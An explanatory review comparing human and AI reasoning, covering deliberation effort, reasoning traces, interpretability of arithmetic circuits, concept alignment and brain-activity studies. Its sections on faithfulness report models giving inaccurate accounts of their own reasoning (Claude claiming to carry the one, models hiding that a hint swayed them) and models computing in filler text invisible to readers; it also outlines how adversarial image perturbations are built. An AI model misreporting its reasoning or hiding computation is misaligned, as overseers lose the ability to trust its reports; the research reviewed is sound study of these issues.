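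These models had little information they could use. In the experiment with two invented options, neither model agreed with people significantly more often than chance, while a much simpler program that compares words by their letter sequences agreed 66% of the time. A language model's tokens often don't line up with the parts of a word that carry meaning for a reader. O4-mini's answers were also unstable. It gave the same answer in all three runs on 16% to 32% of items, depending on the experiment and prompt, while coin flips would match on 25%. If a model can't use the cues that make an item easy for people, there is no reason to expect the same items to be easy for it. The match in effort between models and people therefore probably depends on the task being difficult because of something both can detect, such as the number of steps in a sum or the closeness of two options.

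### Longer attempts, right and wrong

A correlation across problems shows whether effort rises with difficulty (difficulty registration), but not how a system distributes further work once it has run into difficulty (deliberation allocation). Suppose people average five minutes on a hard puzzle and one minute on an easy one, while a model averages 5,000 tokens and 1,000. The averages could match in this way even if the people who solved the hard puzzle spent six minutes on it and those who failed gave up after four, while the model wrote 4,000 tokens when it succeeded and 6,000 when it failed.

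ARC puzzles that took people longer also got longer traces from the models. On the same puzzle, however, people spent longer on successful attempts than on failed ones, while the models produced longer traces when they failed. The estimates for the short stories about causes went in the same direction. On a third task, about relations between items, successful attempts were longer for both groups when researchers analyzed each separately, but a joint analysis of the problems both groups attempted still found a difference between people and models.

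The additional work also differs between people and models. Longer human attempts at ARC puzzles include more actions on the grid. The models' failed traces contain more hedging than successful traces of about the same length, and on the relational task they contain more repetition. One plausible reason for the contrast is that people who see no way forward give up early, which makes their failures short, whereas a model may keep repeating the same steps until it settles on an answer. If this is right, people and models differ in how they judge whether more work is worthwhile, even where the same problems are hard for both.

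*How AI agents search* (2026) describes a related pattern in AI agents that answer questions by running a series of searches. In most of the combinations of agent and search tool tested, correct answers tended to come with shorter traces and fewer repeated searches. The differences were small, and this is weaker evidence than a comparison of attempts at the same problem, because a hard question can cause both a long search and a wrong answer.

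Extra thinking can itself make performance worse. People can get worse at recognizing a face after describing it in words, for instance. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2025) tested models on tasks that people do worse when they deliberate. On three of these, written reasoning also hurt the models badly, and o1-preview scored up to 36.3 percentage points lower than GPT-4o, which doesn't write a long trace before answering. On the other tasks, written reasoning sometimes helped, sometimes hurt and sometimes made no difference. So knowing where deliberation hurts people can help identify where it might hurt a model, but doesn't reliably predict it.

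### Gathering evidence and using it

Most of these problems come with all the necessary information. A doctor, by contrast, has to decide which test to order as well as what the results mean. *Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs* (2026) separates the ability to choose what to find out ("sampling") from the ability to use the findings ("inference"). The experimenters compared people and a range of language models with near-optimal strategies.

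Extended reasoning greatly improved the models' inference and made their beliefs shift more like people's as evidence came in. To find out what had changed, the experimenters fitted the same mathematical description of departures from ideal behavior to both people and models. With extended reasoning, the models became more like people in how they accumulated evidence and turned beliefs into choices, but their sampling improved only modestly.

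This fits the results of the games with potions and hidden prizes, where most models also explored differently from people. A test that supplies all the evidence in advance would miss this difference and could make a model's reasoning look more human than it is.

In another set of games, players had to discover the rules. Reasoning models matched human learning more closely than game-playing agents trained by reinforcement learning did, and they predicted the players' brain activity about ten times better. But when the researchers altered parts of what the models did, they found that the match with brain activity came from how the models represented the current state of the game, not from the planning or reasoning that followed.

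### Thinking aloud and writing a trace

Token counts don't show what a trace contains. The 28 elements in Li and colleagues' comparison include breaking a problem into parts, working backward from a goal, checking a step and recognizing the limits of one's own knowledge. To compare people and models directly, the researchers used 30 problems that needed no special expertise. Ten were word problems with clear answers, ten required a diagnosis and a remedy, and ten were open-ended cases. People talked through the problems, and 15 open models each wrote one trace per problem. None of the models is among the strongest of late 2026, and many were small even when they came out.

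One problem concerns a close friend who is warm in person but takes a day or two to answer texts. A participant and Olmo-3-7B, a small open model, both concluded that the friends had different communication styles. The participant wrote 285 words and kept returning to their own feelings, such as their need for timely replies. The model used 744 words to work through the situation step by step, as an outside observer.

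Every element that people used also appeared in the models' traces, and after a correction for length, 25 of the 28 were more common in the models. Some of that gap is probably due to the method, because people tend to leave well-practiced steps unsaid when they think aloud. An element missing from a recording may still have been part of the thinking. Two elements, awareness of the situation and awareness of one's own knowledge and abilities, were more common in people even though the human recordings were sparser, so those differences are less likely to be due to the method.

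The groups differed more clearly when they got the answer wrong. GPT-4.1 scored each trace on each element, from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present). The averages below are corrected for length.

| | People, correct | People, incorrect | Models, correct | Models, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical coherence | 1.81 | 1.02 | 1.94 | 1.76 |
| Checking individual steps | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
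| Judging overall progress | 0.69 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 0.46 |

When people got a problem wrong, their reasoning was usually less coherent and contained more remarks such as "I am not good at this type of problems." The models' incorrect traces stayed coherent but contained far less checking than their correct ones. Li and colleagues suggest that a language model may write locally consistent text by default, regardless of the quality of its reasoning. It is unclear whether less checking causes the mistakes, because models may check less on problems that are hard to check, and those may also be the problems they get wrong.

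Some evidence supports the second explanation. Ill-structured problems, such as a dilemma between two reasonable positions, have unclear goals or no single right answer. The models checked their steps and progress much less on these than on problems with a clear answer, while people checked about as much on both. As problems became less clear, people also kept closer track of their goals and the limits of their knowledge, while models did so less. This may reflect training that rewards answers a program can verify, since checking helps most visibly on problems with such answers.

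Models also often start solving before they have described the problem. In the larger set of traces, they most commonly began by reasoning forward from the known facts, as in 36% of traces on algorithmic problems and 45% on diagnosis problems. Success was most associated with first picking out the relevant facts and constraints. People most often did this on the diagnosis problems and open-ended cases. On simple word problems, however, successful people and successful models both began by reasoning forward.

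Li and colleagues then tested whether a better order would help. For each type of problem, they took the sequence of elements most associated with success, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn it into instructions, and placed these before the question. For a dilemma, the instructions were to identify the conflicting positions, think of possible resolutions, then work out where each one leads. The five most accurate models gained 9.7 percentage points on ill-structured problems and 18.8 on dilemmas. The five least accurate lost 3.6 points on average across all types of problem, although individual results varied widely.

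The gains on ill-structured problems may be too high. These problems have no answer key, so GPT-4.1 graded the answers against references written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude also wrote the instructions, which may have steered answers toward the kind of response it would give. The stronger models' gain of 5.9 points on well-structured problems is more reliable, since most of those problems have answers that don't depend on Claude. This gain suggests that capable models have useful ways of reasoning that they don't always apply. It is weaker evidence that copying people would help, because the sequences came from successful model traces. Successful human reasoning shared five of the seven elements in the typical successful model sequence, but the weakest models did worse when given such a sequence to follow.

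## Do AI systems use the same procedures inside?

A model's written steps don't show how it produces each token, so researchers have to look inside the network to find its procedures. Arithmetic is a good place to start because the method people learn at school is well known. To add 36 and 59, people add 6 and 9 to get 15, write 5, carry 1, and then add the tens to get 95.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

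Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by Anthropic, answers this question without writing any steps. Individual neurons in the model are hard to interpret, so the researchers trained a substitute network of 30 million units, called features, to imitate the model's internal activity. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 6. The researchers then calculated how strongly each active feature influenced the others and the answer, and removed the weak connections to get a diagram of the main influences for that one question.

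In the diagram for 36 + 59, two paths run side by side. One estimates the size of the sum: features for "about 36" and "about 60" lead to a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the last digit: features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 lead to one that works like an entry in a memorized addition table, and from there to "ends in 5". Later features combine the results. The answer has to be 95, because the nearest alternatives ending in 5 are 85 and 105. The estimate can be off by as much as four without spoiling the answer, and no step corresponds to carrying. (The full diagram is messier, with estimates of several degrees of precision.)

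The diagram describes the substitute network, so the researchers tested it by changing the activity in Claude itself. The feature for 6 + 9 was also active in text that doesn't look like a sum, including a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the 6 + 9 feature with the one for 9 + 9, Claude's predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the feature supplies the last digit.

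They also interfered with 36 + 59 itself. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer to 98, and suppressing those for a number ending in 9 changed it to 91. The tens digit stayed 9 both times, which is good evidence that the paths are largely separate. The wrong final digits are harder to explain. Claude would get 98 if it added the remaining 9 to itself, but in the other case, adding the remaining 6 to itself should have given 92.

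When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, "carried the 1" and added the tens. They traced that conversation too and found the same features behind the answer, so the explanation was unfaithful. Lindsey and colleagues think this happens because Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations of the school method in its training text, while its own way of doing sums formed in its weights as it learned to predict text.

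This is strong evidence about one sum but much weaker evidence about the model as a whole. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. They say that even in those cases the diagrams capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The substitute network copies the original imperfectly. It also reuses the original's attention patterns, so the method can show what information moved between tokens but not why.

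### Adding by rotation

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found that three open models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, internally represent the numbers 0 to 99 roughly along a helix, a shape like a spiral staircase. Height on the staircase corresponds to a number's size, and position around it corresponds to the number's place in a repeating cycle. The models use cycles of 2, 5, 10 and 100 at once.

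The cycle of 10 is like a clock face with ten hours, spaced 36 degrees apart. The number 36 sits at the same place as 6, at 6 × 36 = 216 degrees, and 59 sits at the same place as 9, at 9 × 36 = 324 degrees. To add 36 and 59, the model adds their angles: 216 + 324 = 540 degrees, or one full turn plus 180 degrees. Since 180 ÷ 36 = 5, the sum ends in 5. The other cycles work the same way.

| Circle | Place of 36 | Place of 59 | Place of the sum |
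|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

The circle of 100 gives the answer by itself, but *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an article from the interpretability company Goodfire, suggests that a model needs the others because large circles are imprecise. On the circle of 100, 95 and 96 are only 3.6 degrees apart, but on the circle of 2 they are on opposite sides.

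A network can store a point on a circle as two coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle. It could then add angles with the trigonometric rule cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B. For 216 and 324 degrees this gives (−0.81 × 0.81) − (−0.59 × −0.59), or about −1, which is the cosine of 180 degrees. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect the models do something like this, but they couldn't find the step inside the network.

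They had better evidence that the models use the helix. They gave a model a sum with the wrong first number, then inserted the helix code for the right number and measured how far the output moved toward the right answer. The helix had 86% of the effect of inserting all the original activity at that point in the network. A smooth curve with as many terms had 37%. On some other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, the helix did worse than a general-purpose summary of the activity, so it doesn't fully explain how models handle numbers.

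The cycles in this procedure probably come from human text, even though the procedure seems alien. People write numbers in decimal, where the last digit repeats every ten numbers, and Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that decimal digits are themselves a kind of helix.

### Rotation or rules of thumb?

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had studied some of the same models and reached a different conclusion. They argued that the models rely on a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or memorized answers. For example, when Llama 3 8B computes 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. Each neuron raises the scores of the answers that fit its pattern, and 158 ends up with the highest score.

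About 200 neurons per layer were enough to get the sums right, and 91% of them fitted a pattern the researchers could describe. On the problems a type of neuron should help with, accuracy was 95%, and switching off all the neurons of that type lowered it by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy fell less on other problems. The researchers defined the types themselves, and they warn that people who study networks tend to find the categories they already had in mind.

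The two accounts overlap. A neuron that responds to every sum ending in 5 is a rule of thumb, but it could also be one part of a mechanism that finds a place on the circle of 10. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found something like this in Llama 3.1 8B, where 28 neurons in one layer make most of that layer's contribution to addition. Switching them off cut accuracy from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the same part of the layer cut it only to 86%.

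The 28 neurons fall into groups, each tied to one circle, and the neurons in a group together identify the right place on it. Of the two neurons that deal with odd and even, one responds when an even number is added to an odd one, and the other when both numbers are even. Together they mark the sum's place on the circle of 2, though each looks like a narrow rule by itself. When the researchers switched off only these two neurons, the model gave less probability to the right answer and more to the neighboring numbers.

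Llama uses the same neurons for calendar questions. When asked which month is six months after August, it computes 8 + 6 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. The researchers showed this by copying activity from the month question into an ordinary sum, which often made the model answer 14. They also found correct sums in cases where the model's final answer was wrong. For example, the model gets "twenty months after October" wrong, but in 63% of the transfers from failed questions like this one, the copied activity produced the right total (here, 30).

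This is the best attempt so far to settle the dispute, and it suggests that many of the "rules of thumb" are parts of one organized procedure. But it covers only addition in one model, and the researchers had to amplify the circles to ten times their natural size to steer the answers. Nikankin and colleagues also studied subtraction, multiplication and division, and found that nearly half of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), which appeared two months after the work on Llama, still lists heuristics, geometry and Claude's two paths as competing explanations.

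Long sums raise another problem for a model that answers directly, because it has to write the leftmost digits first. People add from right to left, so they know about each carry before they need it. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) found that the models they tested guess whether there will be a carry by looking one digit ahead. In 248 + 352, the hundreds add to 5 and the tens add to 9. The ones add to 10, and their carry raises the tens to 10, so the answer starts with 6. A model that looks only one digit ahead sees the 9 but not the carry from the ones, so it can't tell whether to start with 5 or 6. The models failed on this kind of sum.

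*Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, reports that other work by Baeumel found separate circuits for ones, tens and hundreds, even in models that read a number like 347 as a single token. This is closer to the school method. Models may therefore work in columns as people do, but pass information between the columns differently.

### Facts, rhymes and a diagnosis

Outside arithmetic, some of the traced procedures look more familiar. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". It answered "Austin", and the diagram showed a step from Dallas to Texas and another from Texas to Austin. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". The diagram also showed a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, which worked alongside the two steps.

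Claude can also plan. In a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it", features for "rabbit" became active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. Changing these features' activity at the line break changed the rhyme, but the same change elsewhere had no effect. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

Another prompt described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and abdominal pain. It did not name preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but features for it became active and led Claude to suggest asking about her vision. When the researchers suppressed those features, Claude suggested asking about her appetite instead, which fits the gallbladder and bile duct problems it had also represented. This was a textbook case. In a harder one, about a man with chest symptoms, many influences interacted,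 and the researchers couldn't tell whether Claude was weighing one diagnosis against another.

A person might well describe their own reasoning in the same steps. But these descriptions are coarse, and Claude's addition also looks human when described coarsely, as using a memorized table for single digits and arriving at the sum. The differences appeared only when researchers examined how the parts fit together. Claude's way of getting from Dallas to Texas could differ from a person's in similar ways, so the examples are stronger evidence that Claude and people follow the same order of steps than that they carry out each step the same way.

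### How much a model can do without writing

A person asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas can work out that the state is Texas and remember that for as long as they need it. A language model has a fixed number of layers for each token, so if it identifies Texas too late, too few layers remain to find the capital. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, reports that the number of layers strictly limits how many steps a model can take without writing them out. In some failed cases, researchers got the right answer by feeding the late result back into an earlier layer.

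*Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested whether small models could state a person's year of birth. Every model scored at least 99% when a single fact gave the answer, but most did little better than guessing when the answer depended on a second person. Only the largest models, with 8 billion weights, reached about 50%, and most of their advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of other text came first.

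The leading models are much better. According to *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Gemini 3 Pro answered 46% of two-step factual questions and 18% of three-step ones with no written reasoning. Its scores rose to 60% and 34% when the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the question. The numbers contain no information about the answer, but they give the network more places to compute. The model can therefore use extra text to think without a reader being able to learn from that text what it is thinking.

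*Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (Ryan Greenblatt, 2025) tested how well models solve easy math problems without writing any steps. Claude Opus 4.5 solved half of the problems that would take a person about 3.5 minutes. That time had been doubling every nine months, and at that rate it would be close to nine minutes by the end of 2026. The measure is rough because Opus 4.5 itself estimated how long the problems would take a typical entrant in a high-school math competition.

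A person who works on a problem for three minutes has a long series of thoughts. A model that answers at once can't take as many steps in sequence, because it has a fixed number of layers. It probably does more in parallel, as Claude does when it estimates the size of a sum and finds the last digit at the same time.

### Do models admit what influenced them?

Claude's story about carrying the one is a single example. To measure how often models misreport their reasoning, Anthropic researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions in 2025, so that they controlled one influence on the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning trace mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

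Those models are now old, and others vary widely. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open reasoning models on 498 questions, using the same types of hint. The rate at which models admitted following a hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. It also varied with the type of hint, and when models followed the user's opinion, they admitted it only 53.9% of the time. These rates are approximate, since Young reports that three ways of scoring the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

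Traces reveal more than the answers users see. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4% of them, the trace mentioned the hint but the final answer did not, and in 11.8% neither did. But the test looked for keywords, so a trace could count as mentioning the hint without stating that it influenced the answer, for example by citing a professor's opinion but presenting the model's matching view as independent.

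Learning to reason in writing may make models' accounts of their own reasoning more accurate. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that reasoning models described the cues that swayed them much more reliably than ordinary language models did. They note that their tasks were artificial and tested only one aspect of faithfulness. A model could pass every test of this kind and still be wrong about how it adds, because the tests check whether it reports something in the prompt, while an accurate account of addition would have to describe activity that never appears in the text.

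### People misreport their reasoning too

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which people were wrong about the causes of their own behavior. In one, shoppers judged four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them.

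Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices using common beliefs about why anyone would make them. Outsiders who are only guessing tend to give the same explanations. Lindsey and colleagues think Claude does something similar when it describes the school method. An unfaithful explanation alone therefore doesn't show that a system reasons differently from people, and is, if anything, a similarity between them.

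People describe their steps more reliably when they take them deliberately. A child who adds in columns and says "I carried the one" is usually right, and may have written it down. But a practiced adult might add 36 and 59 by computing 36 + 60 − 1, or by estimating that the answer is in the nineties and then fixing the last digit. Researchers can't test this by replacing the "6 + 9" in a person's head with "9 + 9". The evidence that Claude doesn't use the school method is therefore much better than the evidence that its method differs from adults' quick mental arithmetic. The case for a difference is stronger on long sums, where models have to estimate carries that people would already have worked out.

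The procedure matters because it affects which errors occur. Someone who believed Claude's account of how it adds 36 and 59 would watch for 85, the result of forgetting to carry the one. When researchers interfered with the last-digit path, Claude produced 98 and 91. Its explanation would not lead a user to expect either answer, though these errors were artificially induced and Claude's natural mistakes may be different.

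## Do AI systems divide the world into the same concepts?

The procedures that researchers traced in Claude operate on concepts such as Texas, rabbits and numbers ending in 6. Sound reasoning can still go wrong if it uses concepts that differ from ours. For example, a robot told to keep pets away from a road could reason correctly and still let a pet tortoise onto it, if the robot doesn't count tortoises as pets.

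### Meaning and appearance

One way to compare concepts is an odd-one-out task. A person sees pictures of three objects, such as a lemon, a strawberry and a tennis ball, and picks the one that fits least with the others. Someone who goes by meaning will pick the tennis ball, because the others are fruit, while someone who goes by appearance may pick the strawberry, because the others are yellow and roundish. Researchers can use many such choices to work out the dimensions, such as "is an animal" or "is round", that best predict them. They can also get choices from an image network, by finding which two of the three pictures it represents most similarly and counting the third as the odd one out.

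*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) compared the dimensions behind people's judgments with those inside image networks. Many of the networks' dimensions were easy to interpret and seemed to match human ones. But people relied mostly on meaning, while the networks relied mostly on appearance.

A closer comparison also showed that the dimensions that seemed to match human ones only approximated them and were less consistent. For example, the pictures that score highest on a dimension might all show animals, so "animal" seems like an obvious name for it. But the dimension could also give high scores to some objects that aren't animals and low scores to some animals, and nobody would notice this from the highest-scoring pictures alone.

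### Pictures altered to fool a network

Deliberate changes too slight for a person to notice can also make an image network mislabel a photograph, as Christian Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013. In the best-known example, from the following year, a network that had correctly labeled a panda labeled the altered picture a gibbon with almost complete confidence.

Small random changes to a picture rarely make a network mislabel it. An attacker with access to the network calculates whether raising or lowering each number in the picture would make the wrong label more likely, then shifts every number slightly in that direction. Suppose a label's score is a weighted sum of 150,000 numbers, about as many as a small color photograph contains, and the weights average 0.01 in size. Shifting each number by 0.01 in the right direction raises the score by 0.01 × 0.01 × 150,000 = 15, while random shifts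 of the same size would mostly cancel out. Real networks are more complicated, but for small changes they behave enough like a weighted sum for the attack to work.

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that this happens because the networks respond to real patterns that people don't use, not because they malfunction. They took small photographs in ten categories and altered each one so that a network would mistake it for the next category on the list. The network classified cats as deer and deer as dogs, though people would have noticed little change in the pictures. The researchers then trained a new network on the altered pictures, using the first network's wrong answers as labels.

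The new network classified 44% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. If it had learned from what people can see, it would have learned to call cats deer and got nearly every photograph wrong. It must have learned from the faint alterations, so these contained patterns that help to tell cats from deer in ordinary photographs.

People can apparently perceive these patterns to some extent, but they give them far less weight than a network does. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind showed people two altered copies of the same photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the copy altered toward "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on a scale of 255.

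The usual defense is to train networks on altered pictures. As with KataGo and the ring of stones, this has reduced the weakness but not removed it. By 2024, the best networks correctly labeled almost all ordinary photographs in the ten-category test, but the record on altered ones, set by Brian Bartoldson and colleagues, was about 74%. They estimated that people would get only about 90% of the altered ones right, because some alterations the test allows change what a picture seems to show.

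### Are models converging on the same concepts?

If some ways of sorting things fit the world better than others, systems that learn enough about it may end up with similar concepts however they started. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as the Platonic representation hypothesis, named after Plato's idea that what we see is only a shadow of a deeper reality. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), their evidence was that more capable models represent things more similarly, even when one learned from text and the other from images.

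Much of that evidence comes from counting shared neighbors. Suppose the three items closest to "robin" are sparrow, wren and thrush in one model, and sparrow, wren and bat in another. The overlap is two thirds, and averaging the overlap over many items gives a similarity score for the two models.

Larger models can get higher similarity scores even if their representations aren't really more alike. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers, and two 40-layer networks have 1,600, so larger networks have more chances to match by luck. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for such effects by shuffling the items, so that one model's "robin" might be paired with the other's "teapot". Any similarity that remains after shuffling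 is due to chance, so only a score above that level is evidence of a real match.

After this correction, larger models were still more similar to each other in which items they placed close together. But their overall similarity, measured across the whole arrangement of items, mostly stopped rising with model size. The models placed the same items near each other, but not at the same distances.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction itself can make the trend disappear because of how it treats the best match across layers. They therefore consider it unresolved whether the overall arrangements converge. They also point out that the hypothesis requires a very strong kind of agreement, while the evidence is of shared neighbors, one of the weakest kinds.

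*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also warns that the apparent convergence may partly reflect chance correlations. This is less of a concern for shared neighbors, since that result held up after the shuffling, but it is a fair objection to the larger claim that models are converging on reality itself. Even *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), which calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", finds no consensus on what the models are converging to. They may be converging partly on what people pay attention to, since they learn from photographs that people chose to take and sentences that people chose to write.

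### Better vision that is less like ours

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) draws a prediction from the Platonic hypothesis. If better models approach an accurate picture of the world, and brains also contain one, then whatever makes models more alike should also make them more like brains.

As image networks got better at recognizing things, they at first became more like primates, both in what they perceived and in how well they matched brain activity. But in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) found on three benchmarks that this likeness has stopped growing, and in some cases has declined, as networks have reached or passed human accuracy. They suggest that the networks may have adopted visual strategies that primates don't use.

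This is compatible with models becoming more like one another. Networks can become alike in ways that people don't share if they all learn from enormous collections of internet images and are all scored on accuracy. Scoring on accuracy favors any feature that predicts the label, and Ilyas's experiment shows that people barely use some of these features. Similarly, in the tests of reasoning errors, the systems closest to people were not the strongest.

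### Brain activity during video games

Seeing an object is a small part of understanding a situation, so researchers have also compared AI models' representations with brain activity in people who are learning and making decisions. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used brain scans of 32 adults learning unfamiliar video games. Each person played six games on a grid. The objects were shown as plain colors, so players had to discover which ones to collect, push or avoid. Eight reasoning models played the same games from text that gave each object's color and position.

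The models needed about as many steps as people to win a level for the first time, while game-playing agents trained by reinforcement learning needed vastly more. But a typical later win on the same level took people 32 steps and the models 45 to 88, depending on the model. This was mainly because some models repeated their first winning route exactly, even when a shorter one had appeared in their reasoning traces. Larger models did this less. The models solved 11% to 65% of the levels, compared with 75% for people.

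For the brain comparison, the researchers gave the model a description of what a person was seeing at each moment of their game, rather than having the model play, and recorded its internal activity before it wrote anything. They then fitted a formula to predict the person's brain activity from the model's activity, and tested it on recordings they had held back. In visual areas of the brain, the best models' predictions correlated with the real signal at about 0.07 to 0.10, while the best game-playing agent's stayed below 0.015.

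The tenfold advantage is real, but a correlation of 0.10 accounts for only 1% of the variation in the signal. Brain scans are noisy, and Botos and colleagues note that studies of people listening to stories report similar numbers. They couldn't reliably estimate how well a perfect model would do. The game-playing agents were also a weak baseline, because a language model with random weights predicted brain activity about as well as they did. Comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same design is more informative. The trained models did more than six times as well, so most of the match comes from something they learned.

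Based on further tests, Botos and colleagues attribute the match to how the models represented the current state of the game, not to planning or reasoning. Scrambling the order of the moments weakened the match, which shows that it depended on how the game unfolded. But neither adding hints about how such games work nor removing 90% of the history available to the model changed the match much. The comparison does not yet include the brain's signals of learning and planning.

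The representations of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mid-sized model, predicted brain activity best in every group of regions, but the much larger DeepSeek V4-Pro came closest to the human pattern of play. Other programs may be better models of how people work out the rules. *Brain alignment of reasoning and action representations from vision-language and action models* (2026) describes an earlier finding that a program that infers explicit rules predicted activity in the front of the brain better than a reinforcement learning agent did. Botos and colleagues tested only the part of that program that represents the rules, not the parts that plan and explore.

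### Chess concepts that people lacked

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. It never studied human games, so it may have concepts that human players lack. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find such concepts and teach them to people.

When AlphaZero chooses a move, it compares possible continuations of the game. The researchers searched its internal activity for patterns that were consistently stronger along the continuations it preferred than along those it rejected. They treated each pattern as a candidate concept and kept the ones that seemed to be missing from human games and that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples. These concepts had no names, so the researchers collected positions that could illustrate each one to a player.

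Four top grandmasters first tried to find the best moves in a set of these positions. They then studied AlphaZero's choices and tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four improved, but with so few players, some of the gain could have come from practice with an unusual kind of puzzle. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), the grandmasters' comments suggested that they had understood some of the ideas explicitly, though it is hard to judge how fully.

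Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may contain chess knowledge that people lack but can learn. This is a reasonable conclusion about the concepts they tested. But they had already discarded any concept that the weaker program couldn't learn, so the experiment can't show how much of AlphaZero's chess knowledge people could learn.

Chess is also a favorable case, because a teacher can set puzzles with clear answers. Science has no obvious equivalent, and the physicist Mario Krenn expects computers to produce solutions in physics fairly soon that physicists can't understand. This may already have happened in mathematics. *Mathematicians Can't Make Sense of How OpenAI's Agents Solved One* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in September 2026 mathematicians were still working through OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, because they found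 the proof nearly incomprehensible. The proof doesn't necessarily use alien concepts, since a long argument can be hard to follow even if every part of it is familiar.

### Neurons that people can understand

Until recently, most researchers thought that a network's individual neurons were a poor place to look for concepts. Anthropic (2023) cited a neuron in the image network Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same ones. This is one reason researchers train substitute features, as Lindsey and colleagues did to study Claude.

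*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata of Goodfire, argues that the field misread its evidence. A later look at the cat-and-car neuron suggested that it responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the open language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. These figures depend on how much weak activity is included and what counts as one job. For instance, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

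*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which Anthropic published in November, examines both what makes neurons active and what they add to a model's output. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B makes the word "John" more likely both in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel.

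That neuron is easy to understand, but people wouldn't normally put a password cracker and an evangelist in the same category. The grouping makes sense for a system that has to predict the next word. Cammarata describes another neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". People can follow how that happened, and they can see a V shape in both a cat and a car, but they don't sort things in these ways. A network could therefore be fully understandable and still divide the world differently from us. Similarly, people can learn how Llama adds by rotating around circles, though they don't normally add that way themselves.

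### Finding what one can name

Researchers disagree about how much of a network can be understood. In Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim* (2026), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says Cammarata's work is interesting but doesn't significantly change the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01% of the top models' inner workings.

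Part of the difficulty is a selection effect, because researchers find it easiest to report the concepts they can name. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that the more strongly a neuron responds, the more precisely they can describe what it does. They don't think focusing on strong responses leaves out much that matters. When they switched off the weakest 92% of the neuron activity they studied in one model, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

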